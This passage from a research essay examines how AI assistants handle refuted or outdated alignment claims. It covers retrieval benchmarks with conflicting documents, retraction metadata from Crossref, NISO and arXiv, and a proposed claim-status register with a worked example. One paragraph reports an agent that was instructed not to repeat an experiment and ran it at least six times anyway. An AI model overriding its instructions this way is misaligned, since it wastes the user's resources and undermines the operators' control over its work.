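
### When it returns outdated and current documents together

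A search often returns both the outdated and the current version of a fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from successive monthly copies of Wikipedia and tried 10,000 of its questions on three models. They gave the models the current date and each passage's last modification date, and told them to prefer the newest information. Even so, adding one outdated passage to the current one lowered Llama 3.1 70B's share of correct answers by about ten percentage points, to 83%. Adding irrelevant passages instead made almost no difference.

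The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the newest passage first and 75% with the oldest first, but Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time with the newest first and 70% with the oldest first, so no single order suits every model.

When the search ranked newer pages higher, the chance of an outdated page among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of a page with the correct answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. In an alignment collection, a strong preference for new documents could similarly push a 2021 result that still holds down in the rankings.

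More recent models handle outdated pages better. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about changing facts. Live web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed, the main cause was usually conflicting pages, even though the models had found the evidence they needed.

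The team gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly with only the right evidence and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the set also included pages answering a slightly different question, such as pages giving a United States record when the question was about the world record. Many of these pages were newer than the correct one, so choosing the newest document no longer worked.

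Hu and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy for this reason. The same problem exists in alignment research. A search for CCS could return the 2022 paper, the 2023 refutation, and the 2026 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which still credits CCS. An assistant that trusted the newest of the three would accept the old claim again.

Having a model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the documents included deliberate misinformation, but slightly lowered it when they were merely outdated. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents that search repeatedly before writing an answer. A single plausible document could mislead them even when the available records contained enough information to find the truth, and stronger verification only partly fixed this.

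All of these tests use questions with one agreed current answer. Medical research is more like alignment research, because its papers can contradict each other without an official ruling. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) gave five models medical abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The answers' word overlap with official medicine leaflets was 18% lower on average when the models were given the most contradictory abstracts than when they were given the most relevant ones. However, word overlap is a crude measure of accuracy, and most of the models were small.

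### Dates help less than a statement that the claim no longer holds

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can use dates to decide if a document still applies. For each of 50 reversals, they kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same. They changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, from before the reversal to after it.

| Information about validity | Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer correctly | Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer correctly |
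|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| A sentence saying when the old advice stopped applying | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| The same information in a small table | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

With dates alone, the models had no direct evidence that anything had changed. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stayed true until 2022. Its publication date therefore can't show when the fact expired. Once the prompt included the end date, the models only had to compare two dates. Smaller models improved much less.

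A notice that a claim has been refuted is probably much more useful in the prompt than in the training text. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues tried in training text hardly affected belief in plausible claims. A search tool could add such a notice to the prompt automatically if alignment writing had status records that the tool could read.

A model can recognise a warning and still answer incorrectly. In a separate test, Llama labelled every outdated medical recommendation as superseded, but sometimes still followed such recommendations when answering. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its success with the outdated ones partly reflects a tendency to overuse the label.

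### An unlinked critique

A researcher might ask an assistant whether CCS reveals a model's knowledge, but the collection's entry for the 2022 CCS paper doesn't link to the 2023 refutation.

Unlearning can help only if a developer already knows about the refutation. The missing link makes this less likely, and developers probably couldn't rely on a model to list refuted claims, because models handle retractions poorly, as Thelwall documented. A developer who knows about the refutation could also train the model to give the correct answer, which would be more useful than training it not to give the old one.

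Retrieval doesn't need anyone to have connected the two papers in advance. The refutation names CCS many times, so a keyword search would probably find it. Searching by meaning should also work reasonably well. In a small test of 98 pairs of statements, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and duplicates 0.80. Scores this close don't distinguish a refutation from a restatement, so the model has to read both documents to decide which it has found.

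| | Unlearning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Who must already know that the claim failed | The developer, before training | Nobody, if the search finds the critique |
| What else it needs | Access to the weights, questions in many wordings, and examples of knowledge to keep | The critique in the collection, and a model that can judge it |
| When a new refutation appears | Another round of training | A new document in the collection |
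| If everyone misses the critique | The model keeps the claim | The old paper may override a correct answer |

Retrieval is the better fix for this question, as long as the assistant searches for both the method and criticism of it. A forum comment that refutes a post without naming the method would be harder to find with either search.

The two repairs might interfere with each other. If a developer used unlearning to remove the CCS argument from a model and then gave the model a search tool, the tool could return the 2022 paper and put the argument back into the prompt. The model might then be more likely to accept the argument if unlearning had also weakened its knowledge of the refutation.

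### Forgetting that a method failed

Another drawback of successful unlearning is that the assistant couldn't warn a researcher that people had already tried the CCS argument and found a flaw in it. It might even propose the same idea as a new one. A developer could include the history of the dispute in the knowledge to keep, but the training goals would then conflict, because training would make "coherent answers reveal knowledge" less likely while trying to preserve "researchers argued in 2022 that coherent answers reveal knowledge".

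Chauhan suggests that tests of AI scientists could also recognise when a system explains why nobody should use a retracted result. An assistant has to remember the result to give such an explanation.

Records of failure can be useful. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, had agents work on a system of equations for interacting waves and recorded what they tried. Each failure record described the attempt, what went wrong and what to do instead. Other agents then tried three new problems in the same system. They solved none without the records, one with only the success records, and all three with only the failure records. Three problems are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the result makes sense. A method that worked on one problem may not work on the next, and the failure records showed where such methods failed.

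A record doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent still tested it at least six times across several runs, reasoning each time that the context was different. Wang's agents had to mark every record as adopted or rejected, and give a reason, before they could propose an experiment. An alignment assistant could be required to do the same with each critique it finds before it recommends a method.

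## What a status record for alignment writing would need

A status record is structured data on whether a claim still stands, with links to the evidence. Scholarly publishing already has such records for retracted papers, but far fewer for papers refuted without a retraction, which is the usual case in alignment research.

### How publishing records a retraction

Most journals register their DOIs, and the data that goes with them, with an organisation called Crossref. Some of Crossref's retraction data comes from publishers, who report their own retractions. The rest comes from the database of Retraction Watch, a news site on withdrawn research. Its staff search publishers' websites and scholarly databases and check each entry by hand.

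Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023. At the time, Crossref (2023) counted 14,000 retractions from publishers and 43,000 from Retraction Watch, or about 50,000 without the overlap, so publishers had reported fewer than a third of the known retractions. By November 2026 the database had more than 68,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*.

The fields listed in the documentation for Crossref's *Retraction Watch* include the dates and DOIs of the paper and the notice, a reason from a fixed list, and the type of notice, which can be a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern (an editor's warning of possible problems) or a reinstatement. Coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete. No field identifies which claim in a paper failed.

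Crossref also records who reported each retraction. In a sample record that Crossref published, the same retraction appears twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. An alignment record could use the same design to list both an author's verdict and a critic's.

The standards body NISO (2024) recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before the title of a retracted paper, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that begins with the word "Retracted". It also recommends that the paper and the retraction notice link to each other, that the notice be free to read, and that every page of the PDF have a header with the retraction date. The header could help search tools that split papers into pieces, because each piece might still contain the warning if the program that extracts the text keeps headers.

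NISO's recommended practice for communicating retractions does not cover corrections or the decision to retract. Its labels also do not flag later papers that repeat a retracted finding. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, reports that about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

Retractions are also slow. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on a new study by the US National Academies, gives the typical delay as about 2.4 years from publication. Nobody knows how much of that is the journal's own delay, because journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem. The study recommends that they do, and that most reviews take no more than 12 weeks. According to the National Academies' summary, *Corrections and Retractions*, the study also calls for interim notices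 during reviews and free, machine-readable data on corrections as well as retractions.

### Versions and withdrawals on arXiv

Many alignment papers never go through a journal, so their status depends on what arXiv records. arXiv numbers each version of a paper and keeps the old ones available. To withdraw a paper, its authors submit a new version that contains only a notice, usually with a reason in the comments field. A scraper that saved only the first version therefore has the claim but no sign that it was withdrawn, and fetching only the latest version retrieves just the notice.

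Critics can't add anything to a paper's page. Farquhar and colleagues published a challenge to contrast-consistent search (CCS), but only Burns and colleagues could have added a note about it to the 2022 paper. Version numbers also don't show what changed. For example, the 2026 paper by Armstrong and colleagues now has a much more sceptical title, but a program would have to compare the versions to find which claims the authors dropped.

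In 2025 Crossref added a field that marks a preprint as withdrawn or removed (*Version 5.4.0 metadata schema update now available*). The field doesn't cover arXiv's own DOIs, which arXiv registers with another agency, DataCite.

### Marking that one paper disputes another

An ordinary citation doesn't show whether the later paper builds on the earlier one or disputes it. The Citation Typing Ontology, a vocabulary that David Shotton published in 2010, includes terms for this, such as "supports", "disputes", "refutes", "corrects" and "qualifies", but few authors use them. The commercial service scite uses a program to sort citations into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning, based on the surrounding sentences. This finds disagreements but doesn't show whether the critic is right.

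Crossref's *Relationships* lists link types for replies, comments, reviews and replacements, but none for disputing or refuting a work. Crossref's newer "type" field for citations identifies data, software and other kinds of cited work (Amdekar, 2026, *Supporting discoverability and research integrity with best metadata practices*), so it doesn't record disputes either.

A "reply" link would still be much better than nothing. If a critic's publisher registers the link, Crossref automatically adds the reverse link to the original paper's record and notes which side claimed it, so the original authors don't have to do anything. The link can also point to an arXiv paper or a web address, but Crossref adds the reverse link only when both works are identified by DOIs.

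This system could also include forum posts. Crossref added blogs as a record type in July 2026 (*Schema 5.5 now available*), and the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar has more than 50,000 posts to update to the new format. A forum would have to commit to keeping its posts online permanently, and someone would still have to enter the links.

### What the forums expose to a scraper

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum run on the same software, which has a public API. A scraper can use it to request a post's text, publication date, last edit date and comments, as well as later posts that link to it. Most refutations would be in the comments and linking posts. The StampyAI dataset has neither, so changing the scraper would recover much of the missing information.

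LessWrong also has a yearly review, in which members review posts from the previous calendar year and vote on which were most valuable. Some reviews explain what has and hasn't held up, and the site stores them as comments marked as reviews. This is the closest the field has to a regular status check. But popular posts get most of the reviews, members vote on value more than truth, and the process can't account for refutations that appear after it ends.

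Nobody seems to maintain a public register of alignment claims and their status. Anthropic's archive of former roadmap goals has dates and statuses, but it covers only one company's plans.

### A worked record

In a fictional example, a 2023 forum post, "Lie probes work everywhere", claims that a probe trained on a model's activations can detect its lies on any topic. Two years later, a paper repeats the experiment. The probe matches the post's reported performance on topics from its training set but does no better than guessing on new ones.

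| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | "Lie probes work everywhere", forum post, version of 14 March 2023 |
| Claim, as written | "The probe detects lies on any topic." |
| Date asserted | 14 March 2023 |
| Status | Partly refuted |
| What still stands | The probe detects lies on topics from its training set |
| What no longer stands | It detects lies on new topics |
| First objection | A comment of 20 March 2023, without an experiment |
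| Replying document | "Lie probes learn the topic", 2 April 2025 |
| Relation | Disputes the claim and repeats the experiment |
| Date checked | 10 November 2026 |
| Judged by | Two interpretability researchers with no part in either work |
| How sure they were | 95% about what stands, 85% about what doesn't |
| Author's response | Says that the new topics were too obscure for the model to lie about |
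| Check again | November 2027, or when another reply appears |

Without the exact version, the record might describe a sentence that the author has since deleted. The record needs separate dates for the reply and the check because the claim failed in April 2025, whether or not anyone had updated the record. It also needs two confidence figures, because a single one would hide that the judges were less sure about the new topics, where the author's objection has some force.

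### The record in training text

A developer could put the record's contents directly after the claim:

> The probe detects lies on any topic. [Checked November 2026: partly refuted. The probe detects lies on topics from its training set. An experiment published in April 2025 found it no better than guessing on new topics.]

Unlike a bare warning, this gives the model a replacement claim to learn, but the old sentence is still there to predict. A developer could deal with that sentence by giving each token a weight in the training loss:

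L = −Σ wₜ log p̂(xₜ | earlier tokens)

With w set to 0 for the refuted sentence and 1 for everything else, the old claim still provides context for the correction, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting those words. This is only a partial fix, because the rest of the post may rely on the claim in every paragraph, and other sites may have unlabelled copies. Developers would have to test whether the weighting changes how a model answers questions about the claim, ideally by comparing it with a model trained on the same correction with ordinary weights.

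### The record in a search tool

A search tool can use the record without any training:

1. The index attaches the record to every piece of the post that states or relies on the claim.
2. When a search returns one of those pieces, the program adds the record and the relevant passage of the 2025 paper to the prompt.
3. The program compares the date that the question is about with the date of the reply.

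If a user asked whether lie probes work on new topics, the assistant would answer that a 2023 post claimed they do and a 2025 experiment found they don't. If the user asked what researchers had reason to believe in 2024, it would give the 2023 claim, because the experiment hadn't been published yet. Large models handled such comparisons well in tests by Ahmed and colleagues, as long as the prompt stated the end date.

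A mistaken record is also easier to fix in a search tool than in a trained model's weights, so it makes sense to try status records in search tools first.

### Documents, claims or links

The easiest scheme to understand gives each document one label, as retraction does. It works for a paper with fabricated data, but neither "refuted" nor "stands" fits the whole CCS paper.

Labelling each claim avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as one claim. Splitting the half-refuted claim in the fictional post into one that stands and one that doesn't would give each a clear status. Other people will have quoted the original sentence, though, so the record has to keep it too, or a program won't recognise it when it turns up elsewhere.

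A third scheme links each document to its replies and lets the reader decide which is right. This takes little work, and two researchers who disagree about CCS could still agree that the 2023 paper is a reply to the 2022 one. But a bad reply gets the same link as a good one, so the assistant has to read both sides and judge, and models in the search experiments by Hu and colleagues often failed when pages conflicted.

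The table estimates the hours of work for the 14,271 documents in the StampyAI dataset. The minutes per document are assumptions, and the hours equal documents × minutes ÷ 60.

| | Label documents | Label main claims | Link replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for CCS | One label for an argument that failed and measurements that stand | "Refuted" for the argument, "stands" for the measurements | A link from the 2022 paper to the 2023 challenge |
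| Where people would disagree | Whether one flaw is enough to condemn a paper | What the claims are, and which have failed | Whether a paper is a reply or just a mention |
| Assumed minutes per document | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Hours for the dataset | 1,189 | 7,136 | 476 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, labelling the main claims would take one person about four and a half years, and adding a second judge would double the labour. Thirty minutes is more than a short post needs but far too little for a disputed theorem. If 5% of the documents each needed an extra eight-hour day, that would add about 5,700 hours.

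A mixed scheme would take much less work. Linking replies across the whole dataset and having two people each spend 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 documents that users retrieve most would take about 1,476 hours, less than one person's working year. The judges could also use the links to decide where to look, since a post with no replies is less likely to need a verdict.

### Who decides that a claim has failed

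The status of some claims is easy to settle. Anyone who can follow the algebra can check the proof of the theorem against CCS. Anthropic is the authority on what its interpretability team aims to do, and a forecast has failed if its date passes without the predicted event. Claims about how to interpret an experiment are harder to settle, such as whether a probe's failure on obscure topics shows that it fails on new topics in general.

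For those, each possible judge has an obvious weakness. The author knows the work best but has a reason to defend it, or may have left the field. The critic has a reason to overstate the damage. The maintainers of a dataset are more neutral but may not know enough about the subject. Journals have had decades to develop common standards and still differ widely. In a comparison of large publishers covered by Retraction Watch, a researcher named Oppenlaender attributes their different retraction rates partly to editorial culture and to how they look for problems. A small group of alignment researchers would also have its own culture.

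One option is to record every judgement under the judge's name and mark a claim "disputed" whenever the judgements differ. This shows disagreement accurately, but taken too far it makes the label useless, because almost every interesting alignment claim has at least one determined critic. A workable rule might reserve "refuted" for cases where two people with no stake in the claim can point to the step that fails or the experiment that contradicts it. "Disputed" would then require a specific objection that the author hasn't answered. Some claims that have in fact been refuted would stay "disputed" for years, but an assistant does less harm by reporting a dispute where there is none than by dismissing a sound result.

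A label can also outlast the consensus behind it. Researchers might avoid a method because it is labelled refuted, and then nobody does the work that could rehabilitate it. Retraction Watch has a "reinstatement" category because verdicts are sometimes reversed, and NISO's guidance allows for an expression of concern that turns out to be mistaken. An unlabelled corpus has a similar problem, because it preserves the consensus of whichever year produced the most text. Dated judgements with a planned re-check at least let readers see how old the verdict is.

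### Letting a model assign the labels

A language model could read 14,271 documents in about a day, which might make the hours in the table unnecessary, but it may have learned the outdated views it is supposed to catch. If it has learned the view that coherence reveals knowledge, it may pass the CCS paper and mark the challenge to it as doubtful.

False alarms are a problem even for a model without that bias. Suppose the dataset has three main claims per document, or 42,813 in all, and 5% of them are superseded. A model that catches 80% of the superseded claims finds about 1,710. If it also flags 5% of the sound claims, it adds about 2,030 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags are right. A 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic, since the chatbots in Metze's study had a much higher rate on Boldt's unretracted papers.

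Models do much better when given the evidence, so it would be safer to have the model only find pairs of documents and quote the sentences that conflict, and leave the judgment to people. They could measure what the model misses by including disputes whose outcome they already know. This doesn't fully remove the bias, because the model might overlook an objection it finds unconvincing, and nobody would see that pair.

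### Keeping the records current

A register that nobody updates becomes another source of superseded claims. Retraction Watch updates its database every working day. Even a yearly search for new replies to all 14,271 documents, at two minutes each, would take another 476 hours, not counting the time needed to assess the replies. Volunteers might manage the first pass, but later ones need funding or a maintainer whose job it is.

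Even careful institutions need a second check. The National Academies had to pause the release of their own study on corrections because some citations gave authors the wrong first names (*Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026). They checked all the citations and published the study five days late.

Gaps in the register could mislead people as much as errors do. NISO warns that both people and machines may take a missing tag to mean there are no concerns. Rogue Scholar's *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) makes the same complaint about science as a whole. Retractions mark only 0.02 to 0.04% of articles, while the post estimates that 40% to more than 80% of the rest is unreliable. That estimate is very high, but a far lower one would still leave most unreliable work unmarked. An alignment register should therefore include a "not checked" status, and search tools should display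 it. Otherwise, labeling 1,000 documents could lead an assistant to rely more on the 13,271 that nobody has examined.
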